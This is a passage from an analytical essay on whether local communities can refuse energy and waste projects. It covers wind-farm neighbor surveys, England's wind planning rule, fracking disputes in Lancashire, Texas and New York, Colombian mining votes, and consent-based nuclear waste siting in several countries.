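If self-interest were the main cause of opposition, people living closest to turbines should dislike them most. Hoen, Firestone and colleagues tested this in 2016 with the first nationally representative survey of Americans living within 8 km of a large turbine, reported in *Attitudes of U.S. Wind Turbine Neighbors*. They drew addresses at random from 1.29 million homes, included extra homes close to turbines, and weighted the answers to correct for this. They received 1,705 responses, a rate of about 18%. The respondents lived around 250 projects in 24 states, according to the US Department of Energy's *Wind Project Neighbor Attitudes Mostly Positive, National Survey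 Reveals*.

Of these neighbors, 57% felt positive or very positive about their local wind farm, 34% were neutral, and 8% felt negative or very negative. After allowing for differences such as whether people could hear the turbines, those living within 1.6 km were more positive than those 5 to 8 km away, which is hard to reconcile with the NIMBY explanation. Attitudes were closely related to whether people thought the turbines suited the landscape, which fits conditional support much better.

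The fairness of the planning process mattered too, as it did in the Australian mining studies. On a five-point attitude scale, people who thought the process had been very fair scored 1.15 points higher than those in the middle category, and people who thought it not at all fair scored 1.12 points lower. Both differences shrank by at least half when the researchers controlled for people's other views about wind power. As with the mine, some people may think the process was fair because they like the result.

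The majority's contentment is poor evidence of how the worst-affected people feel. People who could hear a turbine indoors with the windows closed scored more than a point lower than those who couldn't hear one at all, before the researchers adjusted for views on fairness and wind power. The first group made up about 1% of the population surveyed, so the national average would hardly change even if all of them were miserable.

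A bigger problem with treating the 57% as consent is that everyone in the survey lived near a wind farm that had been built. If opponents had stopped the most hated projects, the survey would have left out the people living near those sites, as Hoen and colleagues acknowledge. Roughly half of the respondents had moved in after construction, and these newcomers were more positive, probably because people who dislike turbines tend to buy houses elsewhere. Their attitude is a reasonable sign that they accept the turbines, but nobody had asked them before the decision to build.

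### Counting the opposition

Stokes, Franzblau and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and predictors of wind energy opposition in North America*, counted the wind projects that people fought. They collected almost 36,000 news articles about wind farms in the United States and Canada from 2000 to 2016. Student coders searched the articles for protests, court cases, attempts to block projects through legislation or permits, and hostile letters to newspapers. A project counted as opposed only if at least three articles described action against it.

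By that standard, 197 of 1,184 American projects (17%) and 41 of 231 Canadian ones (18%) faced opposition. The American rate rose from 13% in the first half of the period to 19% in the second, and the Canadian rate from 8% to 21%. Opponents tended to target larger projects. The opposed American wind farms averaged 110 megawatts, compared with 70 for the others, so about a quarter of the capacity in the study met resistance.

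These figures are probably too low, because the American data came mostly from projects close to completion. When Stokes and colleagues checked a separate list from Columbia University, they found another 25 opposed projects, all but one of which had been canceled. They also cite a study that found some public opposition to 36% of 53 proposed wind farms in the western United States.

The protests were small, with a median of 23 people in the United States and 34 in Canada where journalists gave a number. That supports the idea of an active minority, but it doesn't show how many people objected. Opponents in the United States went to court in 68% of the opposed projects and protested physically in only 37%, and a single lawsuit can represent a whole township or one landowner. Residents who stayed silent weren't necessarily in favor either.

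Stokes and colleagues describe the opponents as wealthier and whiter than average, and argue that when opponents succeed, poorer communities live with fossil fuel plants for longer. Inside Climate News' *Is Race a Major Factor Behind Opposition to Wind Farms?* reported that experts disagree about how significant the racial pattern is. The study's figures support part of the description in each country. In the United States, areas that opposed wind farms were 89% white, compared with 81% elsewhere, but household incomes were almost the same. In Canada, the opposing areas were richer but no whiter. The ability to refuse still seems unequally distributed, which is a problem for any measure of consent that relies on people coming forward.

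### Shares for the neighbors

British supporters of community wind farms often cite Denmark, where local people have co-owned turbines, as proof that local ownership gets more of them built. This is plausible, because a household that earns money from a turbine has a reason to attend the planning meeting that other supporters lack.

In North America, too, community-owned projects were less likely to meet opposition. Communities had some form of ownership in 28% of the unopposed American projects and 19% of the opposed ones, which means that roughly 12% of community-owned projects met opposition, compared with 18% of the rest. The difference is modest, and ownership may not have caused all of it, since residents are more likely to set up a wind farm together where people already like the idea.

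Bell and colleagues were cautious about copying the Danish example in the UK. They noted that a handful of activists can run a "community" scheme that divides the village as badly as a multinational's project would, and they left open whether such schemes would increase capacity. It is also hard to credit Denmark's experience to ownership alone, because its planning rules and energy policy differed from Britain's too.

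Shared ownership improves what residents get from a project but doesn't let them refuse it. If a developer offers shares at £500 each, a family that can't spare £500 still has to live near the turbine. Payments without ownership are no more reliable at winning support. Hoen and colleagues found that people who received money from a wind farm liked it better, but the difference disappeared after controlling for other attitudes. In disputes over nuclear waste, offers of money have sometimes lowered support.

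### England gives local people the final say

In 2015 the British government made community backing a condition for approving wind turbines in England. The Conservatives had promised in their election manifesto to give local people the final say on wind farms. On June 18, *Local planning* (Clark, 2015), a written statement to Parliament by the minister responsible for planning, set out two tests a proposal had to pass before a council could approve it. The site had to be in an area that a local or neighborhood plan identified as suitable for wind energy. After consultation, the developer also had to show that it had fully addressed the planning impacts that affected communities identified and "therefore the proposal has their backing" (Parallel Parliament's *Energy Bill [Lords] (Fourth sitting)* (2016)).

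This change required developers to demonstrate support for a wind farm, where previously opponents had to give the council a reason to refuse it. In principle, this comes closer to consent than most planning systems do, because silence no longer counts as approval.

But the rule didn't define "backing". It set no threshold and provided for no vote, so a community had no recognized way to give its consent. Even if only one household in a thousand objected, a developer couldn't know whether it had passed. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2023), the industry widely took the rule to mean that a single resident's objection could block a project. *A change in the wind*, by the law firm TLT, describes the tests as a form of community veto in practice and says that even limited opposition was often decisive.

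The planning researcher Rebecca Windemer (2023) compared the years before and after:

| England, new onshore wind farms | 2009–2014 | 2016–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications, excluding withdrawn ones | 282 | 14 |
| Approvals | 159 | 12 |
| Turbines approved | 737 | 21 |
| Capacity approved | 1,624 MW | 47.85 MW |

Approved capacity fell from about 270 megawatts a year to about 7, while approvals as a share of applications rose from 56% to 86%. Developers had almost stopped applying, so anyone who judged public acceptance by the success rate of applications would have wrongly concluded that the social gap was closing.

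Planning policy also blocked wind farms, perhaps more than local objectors did. Windemer found that 90% of English planning authorities had no area marked as suitable for wind, so they couldn't approve a new wind farm even if every resident wanted one. Many had no plans to change this. When one council tried to mark suitable areas, the national heritage and nature agencies objected that nowhere in its area was suitable.

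When the UK government announced the planning change, it also said it would end new subsidies for onshore wind, which did not return until 2021. Scottish wind farms lost the subsidies too but weren't subject to the English planning rule, so comparing the two countries can roughly separate the effects of the two policies. Current±'s *UK wind sector poised for massive uptick in onshore planning applications* shows that applications across the UK declined between 2014 and 2017 and then recovered, exceeding 3 gigawatts in 2023. Scotland had over 6 gigawatts awaiting a decision, while England had only about 150 megawatts approved and even less awaiting a decision. Scotland was always likely to get more turbines because it is windier and less densely populated, but its recovery suggests that the planning rule caused much of the lasting decline in English onshore wind development.

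Refusal did affect how much onshore wind England built. The planning consultancy Turley's *Decade of blocked onshore wind farms cost £900 million in economic output* (2025) estimates that England lost about 2.3 gigawatts, compared with the roughly 3 gigawatts it had in operation. Because this is an estimate of what might have happened, by a firm that works for developers, it is better evidence of the scale of the loss than of the exact amount. It also covers only England, and some of the investment may have gone to Scotland. It is unclear whose refusal this was, because in most places the council's plan ruled out wind farms before residents had a particular proposal to consider.

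In September 2023 the government softened the tests. REGlobal's *Onshore wind planning in UK*, which summarizes a parliamentary briefing, says developers now had to address local concerns "appropriately" instead of fully, and councils had more ways to identify suitable areas. Proposals still needed community support. The rule lasted until July 8, 2024, when a new Labour government removed what the UK government's *Policy statement on onshore wind* (2024) called a "de facto ban". Full Fact's *What does the Chancellor mean when she talks about ending 'ban'* (2024) pointed out that England had never formally banned onshore turbines.

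The new UK government wants up to 29 gigawatts of onshore wind by 2030, according to its *Onshore Wind Taskforce Strategy*, and has moved some decisions away from local people. Planning Portal (2025) reported that large onshore wind farms would rejoin the system for nationally significant infrastructure from December 31, 2025, so a minister decides on them instead of the local council. Foot Anstey's *Onshore Wind* describes the government's spring 2026 consultation on also letting people put up some small turbines without a full planning application.

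## What happens when a community refuses and a higher government wants to proceed?

In June 2015 the British government gave local people in England the final say on wind farms. That same month, Lancashire County Council refused to let the energy company Cuadrilla frack for gas at Preston New Road, near Blackpool in northwest England. In October 2016 a minister overturned the council's decision. The same party was still in government, but it favoured shale gas over onshore wind.

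A higher government can overrule a local one in two ways. It can reverse a single decision, as the English minister did, and leave the council in charge of the next application. Preemption goes further and removes the lower government's power to decide at all. Texas did this to its cities over fracking, and preemption is the obvious threat to any town that limits data centers.

### Preston New Road

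To frack for gas, a company drills down and then sideways into rock deep underground and pumps in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure. The water cracks the rock, and the sand holds the cracks open so that the gas can flow out. In January 2014, Prime Minister David Cameron declared that his government was "going all out for shale" (Bradshaw, Devine-Wright and colleagues, *We're going all out for shale*, 2022).

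Lancashire's first four shale applications took 11 to 13 weeks each, according to *Fracking for shale gas in England* (2019), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. Then in 2011 Cuadrilla fracked the first of those wells and caused a magnitude 2.3 tremor, and the government suspended fracking until December 2012. When Cuadrilla applied to drill at Preston New Road in 2014, the council took 56 weeks to refuse. The company won permission on appeal, 122 weeks after it had applied.

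English planning law gave Cuadrilla an advantage over its neighbors. An applicant who is refused permission can appeal, and a minister can take over the appeal and decide it. Neighbors who oppose an approval can only ask a court whether the council acted lawfully. But the minister didn't always side with the company. The application for Cuadrilla's other proposed site, Roseacre Wood, ended in a second refusal after 243 weeks.

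Bradshaw and Waite (2017) studied the public inquiry into the Lancashire appeals and asked how Cuadrilla could drill with neither a social license nor the support of local politicians. Their model treats these as separate permissions and adds a third based on technical risk assessment. A company that lacks local permission may still proceed if national politicians support it. But they warned that continuing conflict could hold back commercial development unless the industry and government dealt with the public's concerns.

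Residents also had few chances to discuss whether England should have a shale industry. Policy@Sussex's *Lessons on public participation from the UK shale gas controversy* (2022) found that official consultations mostly covered measures to help the industry get started or the effects of particular sites. A resident on the route to the well could object to the trucks, but no official process let them object to the policy of developing shale gas.

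Cuadrilla fracked a well at Preston New Road in late 2018, causing tremors of up to magnitude 1.5. The rules required it to pause at 0.5. In August 2019, fracking at the next well caused tremors of 1.6, 2.1 and 2.9 within five days, and Cuadrilla stopped work. Ground movement increases tenfold with each whole step in magnitude, so the largest tremor moved the ground about 250 times as much as one at the limit. That November, during an election campaign, Boris Johnson's government imposed a moratorium on fracking in England.

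### The promise of local support

Liz Truss became prime minister in September 2022, during an energy crisis, and her government soon confirmed that it would lift the moratorium, as Keating reported in *Government moves to lift fracking ban in England*. Truss had promised that fracking would go ahead only where it had local support. This could have given residents the veto that Lancashire's council had lacked, but ministers never defined local support. It could have meant a simple majority or a larger one, among the nearest fifty households, the parish or the whole county.

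England's planning rule for wind farms was just as vague, and that deterred developers. But the definition for shale would have been written by ministers who wanted the gas, so opponents had reason to fear that the test would be easy to pass.

On October 19 the opposition Labour Party forced a vote on whether to make time for a bill to ban fracking. The government won, but dozens of its MPs did not vote with it, and Truss resigned the next day. The Guardian later described the revolt as "the final straw" for her premiership, which a disastrous budget had already weakened. Her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored the moratorium within days. Bob Ward of the Grantham Research Institute, a climate research center in London, attributed the decision to a British Geological Survey report that found fracking could cause earthquakes strong enough to damage buildings.

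The moratorium was still in force in late 2026, but it covered only large operations. English law defines fracking by the amount of fluid a company injects, with a threshold of 1,000 cubic meters for one stage or 10,000 for a whole operation. Hayhurst (2026), in *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking*, reported that companies wanted to frack with smaller amounts at three sites in Yorkshire and Lincolnshire. The energy minister, Martin McCluskey, told Parliament that there was no clear evidence that these operations cause tremors people can feel. In the same debate, Alison Hume, a Labour MP whose constituents live near one of the sites, argued that they would get the same drilling pads, gas flares and heavy trucks whatever the scale of the fracking.

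The government introduced its Energy Independence Bill on November 4, 2026. The bill aims to block fracking permanently, according to Holder's *Energy Independence Bill* (2026). UK Parliament's *Energy Independence Bill* (2026) shows that the bill had completed only its first reading, a formality without debate. McCluskey had said in September that the bill would deliver the ban by ending new licenses. If it does nothing more, a later government could lift the moratorium and let companies with existing licenses frack. Reform UK, a rival party, has promised to "lift any fracking ban immediately" if it wins the next election, according to the student newspaper The Boar (2025).

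### Did opposition or earthquakes stop English shale?

In 2013 ministers expected companies to drill 20 to 40 shale gas exploration wells within two years. The National Audit Office found that by October 2019 England had 12 shale gas wells, seven of them plugged and abandoned, and that Cuadrilla had fracked only three. The government blamed the slow progress partly on low public acceptance, while companies blamed slow permits and the magnitude 0.5 limit on tremors, which was stricter than limits abroad.

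Opposition delayed the industry. One council received about 36,000 responses to its consultations on fracking applications, and three police forces spent £13.4 million on managing protests. At Preston New Road, the council's long deliberation and the appeal together added about two years compared with the earlier applications. But Cuadrilla still got permission and fracked two wells there, stopping only when tremors forced it to.

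The tremors only partly explain why the halt has lasted. After the tremors of 2011, the government let companies resume in less than two years, with new safety rules. The second moratorium has lasted seven years, apart from a few weeks under Truss. One reason is that the 2019 tremors were stronger and happened despite the new rules. Public opinion had also changed. In the government's own survey, opposition rose from 21% in 2013 to 40% in March 2019, while support fell to 12%. Opponents were never a national majority, and most of the remaining respondents had no view either way.

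The 2022 episode helps separate the effect of the earthquakes from that of the opposition. The rock was the same as in 2019, and Truss's government was willing to accept the risk of tremors, but it couldn't win over its own MPs, many of whom represented places where companies might drill. Most likely, earthquakes stopped the drilling and opposition then made it politically hard to restart.

It is much less clear how much gas this kept in the ground. The British Geological Survey's central estimate is that the main shale formation holds 1,329 trillion cubic feet, and Britain uses about 3 trillion a year. A tenth of that gas, the share some industry forecasts assumed companies could extract, would supply the country for about 44 years. But three wells are far too few to show whether that is realistic. England also has different geology from the United States and is more crowded. If the gas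 had proved too expensive to extract, the companies would have left even without the protests.

The halt probably did little to reduce how much gas Britain burned, either. The government had argued that domestic shale gas would replace imports rather than add to consumption. If it was right, Britain kept buying gas from suppliers such as Norway and Qatar in place of shale gas. Because of this displacement, Lancashire's opponents would have slowed English drilling much more than they slowed gas use.

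### Denton's ban lasts seven months

Denton, a Texas city of about 123,000 people, had gas wells inside its limits, at least one of them less than 400 feet from a home. The city had tried regulating them, but activists found that landowners had registered 11,000 acres, about a fifth of the city's area, for gas development, according to the environmental news site Green Source Texas. Drilling companies claimed that wells on this land had to follow only the rules in force when the owners registered it in 2004. Stricter rules might therefore not apply to many of the new wells, so residents campaigned for a complete ban.

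In November 2014, nearly 59% of voters approved a ban. Unlike the vote in Tambogrande, this one was legally binding, but it was open to challenge. The state's land office and an industry association sued within hours of the ban's adoption, arguing that it interfered with state agencies' powers, according to the American College of Environmental Lawyers.

The legislature acted before the court could rule. Governor Greg Abbott signed House Bill 40 on May 18, 2015, making Texas the first state to prohibit local fracking bans. The law took effect immediately because more than two thirds of each chamber had voted for it, according to the law firm Baker Donelson. Cities could still regulate matters above ground, such as noise and traffic, but only in ways that were "commercially reasonable" and didn't effectively prohibit drilling. In *The Denton fracking ban fallout*, Barkley asked whether even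 a permit fee might count as a prohibition if it made a well unprofitable. That uncertainty could lead a cautious city to drop rules it was still allowed to have.

The Texas Tribune (2015) reported that by May 22 one company, Vantage Energy, had told Denton it would resume fracking at eight wells on June 1, and the city had announced that it could not enforce the ban. Some residents wanted to make the state take them to court. But one councilman thought the city would probably lose and wondered whether repealing the ban was better than having a judge declare it illegal, the newspaper reported. The council repealed the ban on June 17, according to Ballotpedia's *Texas House Bill 40 (2015)*.

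### New York's towns keep their bans

Dryden, a town of about 14,000 people in upstate New York, banned gas drilling in 2011 through its zoning rules, which control how people use land. A gas company sued. Under New York law, the state's regulation of the gas industry overrode local regulation, so the company appeared to have a good case.

In *Wallach v. Town of Dryden* (2014), the state's highest court ruled for the town, five to two. It held that the law stopped towns from regulating how companies drill, but not from deciding whether drilling was a suitable use of their land. The court upheld a ban in another town, Middlefield, for the same reason. The judges were interpreting a statute, so the legislature could have overridden such bans by passing a clearer one, as Texas did the following year.

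New York's government, by contrast, had withheld permits for large-scale fracking since 2008 while it studied the effects, and in December 2014 Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration announced a statewide ban, citing health risks. The legislature wrote the ban into law in 2020. Dryden's victory is weak evidence that a town can resist a determined state, because New York never tried to force drilling on it. The ban also didn't stop companies from extracting gas from the same rock formation in Pennsylvania.

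### Cajamarca and what lies underground

In March 2017 Cajamarca, a farming municipality in the Colombian Andes, voted on mining. The South African company AngloGold Ashanti had spent years exploring La Colosa, a large gold deposit there. About 98% of those who voted were against mining, and the company halted work on the project the following month. Several other Colombian municipalities then voted to reject mining or oil drilling.

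An oil company challenged one of these votes, in the municipality of Cumaral. In October 2018, the Constitutional Court held in judgment SU-095 that a municipal vote cannot veto the extraction of underground resources. Colombia's constitution gives those resources to the state, on behalf of the whole nation, so the court said that national and local authorities had to coordinate and that neither could exclude the other. It urged Congress to create a proper way for residents to take part.

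By then, work at La Colosa had been stopped for about a year and a half. The ruling mattered more to the next municipality, where the company would know that a vote could not bind the national government. Residents there had lost their most orderly way of refusing a project, though they could still protest, and a company might still decide that the trouble wasn't worth it.

### The case for overruling

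The Colombian court had a point. If a resource belongs to 50 million people, it is not obvious that the few thousand living above it should decide alone whether anyone can use it.

The problem is worse when a project needs many communities to agree. Suppose a power line to a city must cross 40 districts, each with a 95% chance of saying yes. If they decide independently, the chance that all 40 agree is 0.95^40, or about 13%. The line would probably fail even if almost everyone along the route favored it. Somebody needs the power to overrule a district that refuses, or at least to make it negotiate.

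A local ban can also harm a minority within the community. In Texas, one person may own the surface of the land while another owns the gas beneath it, and a ban makes the gas nearly worthless. Abbott defended House Bill 40 as a protection for private property. The legislators who passed it were also elected, and they represented far more people than lived in Denton. Supporters of the ban could fairly answer that most of those people would never have to live with the noise of drilling.

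These arguments depend on many people needing the project, and in England the government hadn't shown that they needed shale gas. The National Audit Office found that the responsible department had not analyzed the costs and benefits of shale gas. Ministers cited 64,500 possible jobs, a figure from an industry-commissioned report. The department didn't expect shale gas to lower energy prices. It hoped for greater energy security, but was not worried about the security of imports at the time.

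The department replied that an analysis would mean little until test wells showed how much gas the companies could extract. That is a reasonable argument for overruling a council about one or two test wells, but not about the 4,000 wells in some industry forecasts. It would have been fairer to tell Lancashire's residents that the first wells were an experiment, and to promise them a say in what came next.

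Anyone who opposes overruling local refusals on principle also has to accept that communities can block projects they like. Ministers now decide on large wind farms in England, and many people who cheered when Lancashire refused fracking would be glad to see ministers approve turbines over a council's objections.

### When a local refusal holds

Legal authority helped Dryden, and its ban became secure once the state wanted the same thing. Denton's voters had legal authority too, but lost it within a few months. A town's powers usually come from a higher government that can take them back, so they protect the town most when that government has no strong wish to override it.

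When the higher government wants to proceed, delay is a community's best remaining defense. It works well against an early-stage project, as the mining cases also suggested. La Colosa was years from producing any gold. Cuadrilla had no gas to sell when the tremors came, and its months of appeal gave public opinion more time to turn against it. The nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain has never opened, even though the US Congress overrode Nevada's objection in 2002. In Denton, by contrast, the wells and the industry were already there, and Vantage needed only two weeks' notice to start again.

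Of these refusals, only New York's ban and England's moratorium slowed fracking across a whole state or country, and the higher government imposed both. Local opponents helped make those decisions attractive to politicians but could not have made the decisions on their own. In England, a future government could reverse the moratorium without asking Lancashire.

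## Can a siting process give people a real veto? The case of nuclear waste

In 1987 the US Congress chose Nevada, which has never had a nuclear power plant, to take the waste from plants in other states. Spent fuel, the used uranium from reactors, stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Most countries that have it plan to bury it in a deep geological repository, a network of tunnels hundreds of meters down in stable rock. Few people want one nearby. Some governments chose a site and overrode the objections, while others looked for willing communities and left them free to refuse.

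### Yucca Mountain

Congress had started with a fairer plan. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 set up a multi-stage scientific selection process, partly to ease the political difficulty of imposing a repository on a single community, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Developments Relating to Nuclear Waste Storage and Disposal*. By 1986 three candidates remained, in Texas, Washington and Nevada. The next year Congress told the Department of Energy to study only the Nevada site, Yucca Mountain. Texas and Washington were home to the two most powerful members of the House of Representatives, while Nevada had one of the smallest delegations in Congress.

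The law gave Nevada a veto, but Congress could override it, as PBS NewsHour's *Bush Approves Yucca Nuclear Waste Site* (2002) explained. After the president endorsed the site in February 2002, Governor Kenny Guinn formally objected. The House overrode the objection on May 8 and the Senate did so on July 9, by 60 votes to 39, according to AIP's *Senate Vote Allows Yucca Mountain Project to Proceed* (2002). Because a simple majority in each chamber was enough, the veto in effect only let Nevada make Congress vote again.

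Nevada kept fighting by other means. It refused the project water permits, and a chronology from the Nevada Legislature records that it sued over the federal radiation standard in 2001. A court threw out the standard in 2004 because it covered only the first 10,000 years. Then Harry Reid, a Nevada senator who had opposed the project for decades, became Senate majority leader. In 2010 the Obama administration moved to abandon the project, on which the government had spent about $15 billion. In August 2026 the Washington Examiner's *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste* described the site as incomplete and abandoned.

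Nevada did keep the repository out, but it owed much of that to one well-placed senator, and a state without one might have a repository by now.

### How consent-based siting works

Consent-based siting means choosing a location only among communities that volunteer and may withdraw up to a stated point. In its full form it has six steps:

1. The organization responsible for the waste says what kind of place it needs and invites communities to come forward. At this stage they commit themselves only to learning more.
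2. It pays for them to hire their own geologists, lawyers and other advisers, so that they don't have to take the developer's word for everything.
3. It studies the area, first from existing records and then by drilling. This takes years, and the developer may leave if the rock is unsuitable.
4. Throughout the studies, the community can withdraw without giving a reason or paying a penalty.
5. The council, the residents or both vote on a specific project at a specific place.
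6. The two sides sign a binding agreement on matters such as payments, jobs and what waste the repository may take.

The last step makes this kind of consent different from a social license, which people can withdraw at any time. Nobody would spend billions on a repository that the council could cancel after any election, so the right to refuse has to end at some point. In exchange, the community gets an enforceable contract.

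Finland, Sweden, Canada and Britain have each used some version of this process, though not always with all six steps.

| Country | Start of the search | Local decision | Years | Who held the veto | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1983 | Yes, 2000 | 17 | Eurajoki's council | Repository has an operating license |
| Sweden | 1992 | Yes, 2020 | 28 | Östhammar's council, with a narrow exception | Under construction |
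| Canada | 2010 | Yes, 2024 | 14 | Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation | Federal review before construction |
| Britain | 2008 | None | 18 so far | Local councils | No site |

### Finland and Sweden

From 1983, Finland's nuclear industry screened the whole country for suitable rock instead of starting with volunteers, and then drilled at the most promising sites. But a 1987 law required the host municipality's agreement before the government could approve a nuclear facility in principle, and neither the government nor parliament could override a refusal.

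Eurajoki, on the west coast, already had the Olkiluoto nuclear plant. Its council had once opposed burying waste there but changed its policy in the 1990s. The waste company, Posiva, agreed to rent and restore a manor house that the municipality owned, and to lend the municipality money for a new home for the elderly. In January 2000 the council voted for the repository by 20 to 7, and parliament approved the decision in 2001 with only three votes against.

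Finland granted the repository an operating license on October 22, 2026, 22 years after construction began, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026). It is the first spent fuel repository in the world to receive one. Posiva still has to complete tests, and the regulator must inspect the site before any waste goes in. Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026) puts the expected start of disposal in the first half of 2027, but World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that Posiva has given no detailed schedule.

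More than half of the 43 years from the first screening to the license came after Eurajoki had said yes, and much of that time went to engineering and safety checks. The regulator and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026).

Sweden's nuclear waste company, SKB, began looking for volunteer municipalities after local protests disrupted its test drilling in the 1980s. In 1992 it wrote to every municipality to ask which might be interested. Storuman and Malå, two small municipalities in the north, let SKB carry out preliminary studies and then held referendums, in 1995 and 1997. Voters in both said no, and SKB withdrew.

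SKB later concentrated on places that already had nuclear facilities, and drilled in two of them, Oskarshamn and Östhammar. In 2009 it chose Forsmark, in Östhammar. Before choosing, it had agreed with both municipalities on a package of local investment worth up to 2 billion kronor. Three quarters would go to the municipality that did not get the repository, which made the money look much less like a bribe for accepting it.

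Östhammar's council voted 38 to 7 in favor of the repository in October 2020. It had canceled a planned local referendum, so the councillors made the final decision. Swedish law would have let the national government override a refusal if the repository was vital to the national interest and no other site was better, but the government never had to use that power. Joule Post reports that construction at Forsmark began in January 2025.

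### Canada asks two communities

In 2010, Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which the country's nuclear power companies fund, invited communities to volunteer to host a waste repository, and 22 did. It narrowed them down to two areas in Ontario and said it would build only where both the municipality and the local First Nation were willing.

In the northwest, the municipality was Ignace, a town of about 1,200 people. In March 2024, its council signed a hosting agreement worth about C$170 million over several decades. Residents knew these terms when they voted the following month, unlike the voters of Esquel, who never saw the main study of their mine. About 77% were in favor, and the council confirmed the town's willingness in July.

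Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation also voted in favor in November, and the organization chose the area ten days later. But the First Nation said its vote meant that it was willing to go on to detailed assessments, not that it approved the project. It also secured its own regulatory process alongside the federal one. The project has since moved into federal review, and the organization hopes to open the repository in the early 2040s.

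The other municipality, South Bruce, held a binding referendum in October 2024, and the yes side won by 78 votes, with 51.2%. If the organization had chosen South Bruce, nearly half of those who voted would have got a repository they had voted against. A consent process needs a threshold, and no figure is obviously right. A two-thirds rule would have protected that minority, but it would also have let 34% of voters block a repository that the rest wanted.

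A First Nation in Canada had already stopped a nuclear waste project by voting against it. Ontario Power Generation, the province's public power company, wanted to bury waste less radioactive than used fuel near Lake Huron, and had promised not to do so without the support of the Saugeen Ojibway Nation. In January 2020 the nation's members voted against the plan by 1,058 to 170, and the company dropped it after more than 15 years of work.

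### Britain's councils leave

In 2008 Britain invited communities to volunteer to host a nuclear waste site. Two borough councils in Cumbria, in northwest England, came forward, along with the county council. In January 2013 both boroughs voted to continue, but the county voted against. The government ended the search there because it had promised to go ahead only if both levels of local government agreed.

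The government relaunched the search in 2018. It offered each participating area up to £1 million a year for community projects, rising to £2.5 million once deep drilling began, and promised a test of public support before any final decision. Councils kept the right to withdraw, and several of them used it:

- South Holderness, on the Yorkshire coast, joined in January 2024. The local council voted to leave within a month, after a public outcry.
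- Theddlethorpe, in Lincolnshire, joined in 2021 with a former gas terminal as the proposed location. When the developer turned its attention to farmland a few miles inland, opposition grew, and both the district and county councils withdrew in 2025.

The developer itself dropped another area, Allerdale, because it had too little suitable rock. That left two areas in Cumberland, both close to Sellafield, the nuclear complex that already stores most of Britain's highly radioactive waste.

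The British veto is real, since councils have used it and the developer has withdrawn. It has also left the country without a site 18 years after the first invitation. But imposing a site has been no faster in the United States, where Yucca Mountain has produced no repository in 39 years.

### The United States tries again

After Yucca Mountain, the Department of Energy adopted consent-based siting as its policy and funded groups of universities, companies and nonprofits to discuss it with communities. That program ended in March 2026, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory.

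Private companies had meanwhile tried to build temporary storage sites for nuclear waste in Texas and New Mexico, over the objections of both states. In June 2025 the Supreme Court rejected Texas's challenge to a federal license for one of them because the state wasn't entitled to bring the case. Holtec still abandoned its New Mexico project that year because of the state's opposition.

By then the department was working on a larger offer. In January 2026 it invited states to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which could include fuel factories, reactors and data centers as well as permanent disposal of spent fuel. Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Pitch to States Complicated by Spent Fuel Storage Ask* (2026) counted 17 activities on the department's list. Industry insiders said the department really wanted somewhere to put the waste and had included the rest to attract states.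 A department official made a similar point by calling the earlier stages of the fuel cycle "appetizers", according to Axios' *Four states volunteer to host nuclear complexes including waste* (2026).

The Department of Energy received 28 applications from 26 states and chose five contenders in July, according to its *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026). The department said a campus could bring up to $50 billion of investment and nearly 25,000 jobs. The five states signed memorandums to keep exploring the idea, and any that decide to host a campus will sign agreements later. In early December three of them, Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma, moved on to drafting host agreements, according to Patel's *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks* (2026).

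States can choose whether to volunteer, a choice Nevada didn't get. It is less clear whether the people beside the site will have a choice, because a governor can offer a county that hasn't voted on the idea. Utah's proposed campus is in Tooele County, according to KSL's *Utah moves 1 step closer to hosting nuclear energy campus*. In the 1990s the Skull Valley Band of Goshute, a tribe in the same county, agreed to store spent fuel on its reservation, and the state fought the plan until it collapsed. Utah is now volunteering on the county's behalf, after blocking a community there that wanted the waste. The county may well agree, but so far the program has no equivalent of Ignace's vote.

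### Does it help to offer money?

Jobs and investment are the main attraction of the American campuses, and an economist might expect a larger payment to produce more volunteers. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee tested this for *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997). In 1993 they interviewed 305 people in central Switzerland, where the authorities were considering a repository for low- and medium-level waste. They asked whether people would accept the repository at a town meeting if experts had examined their town and the national parliament had decided to build there.

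Just over half (50.8%) said yes. The researchers then asked the same people again, adding that parliament would pay every resident a yearly sum, which ranged from about $2,200 to $6,500. Acceptance fell to 24.6%. When they raised the offer to as much as $8,700 for those who had turned it down, only one person changed their mind. A second survey, of 206 residents, found a smaller drop, from 41.0% to 27.4%, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post about the study.

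Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argued that the money crowded out a sense of civic duty. A man might gladly spend his Saturday helping a neighbor move house but feel insulted if she offered him $10, because the offer turns a favor into a badly paid job. They found little evidence that people took an offer of thousands of dollars a year as a sign of danger. People also don't seem to have been holding out for more money, because the higher offer persuaded almost nobody.

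The survey's design may have exaggerated the effect. People had just agreed to take the waste for nothing when the interviewer brought up money, which could easily make a generous person feel foolish. In a real siting process, residents usually know about the benefits from the start.

Other studies of compensation have had mixed results. *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990) surveyed 1,001 Nevadans and found that yearly payments did not significantly reduce opposition to a repository. Trust in the Department of Energy and fear for future generations mattered more. *Does financial compensation increase the acceptance of power lines?* (2017), a large randomized experiment in Germany, found that payments to the community made no difference and payments to individuals lowered acceptance. But *Nuclear Waste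 in My Backyard* (Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, 2024) concluded from a randomized choice experiment that money combined with a local referendum could solve the siting problem. The vote may make the payment acceptable, since people who can refuse an offer have less reason to see it as hush money. An experiment with hypothetical choices can't establish that, however.

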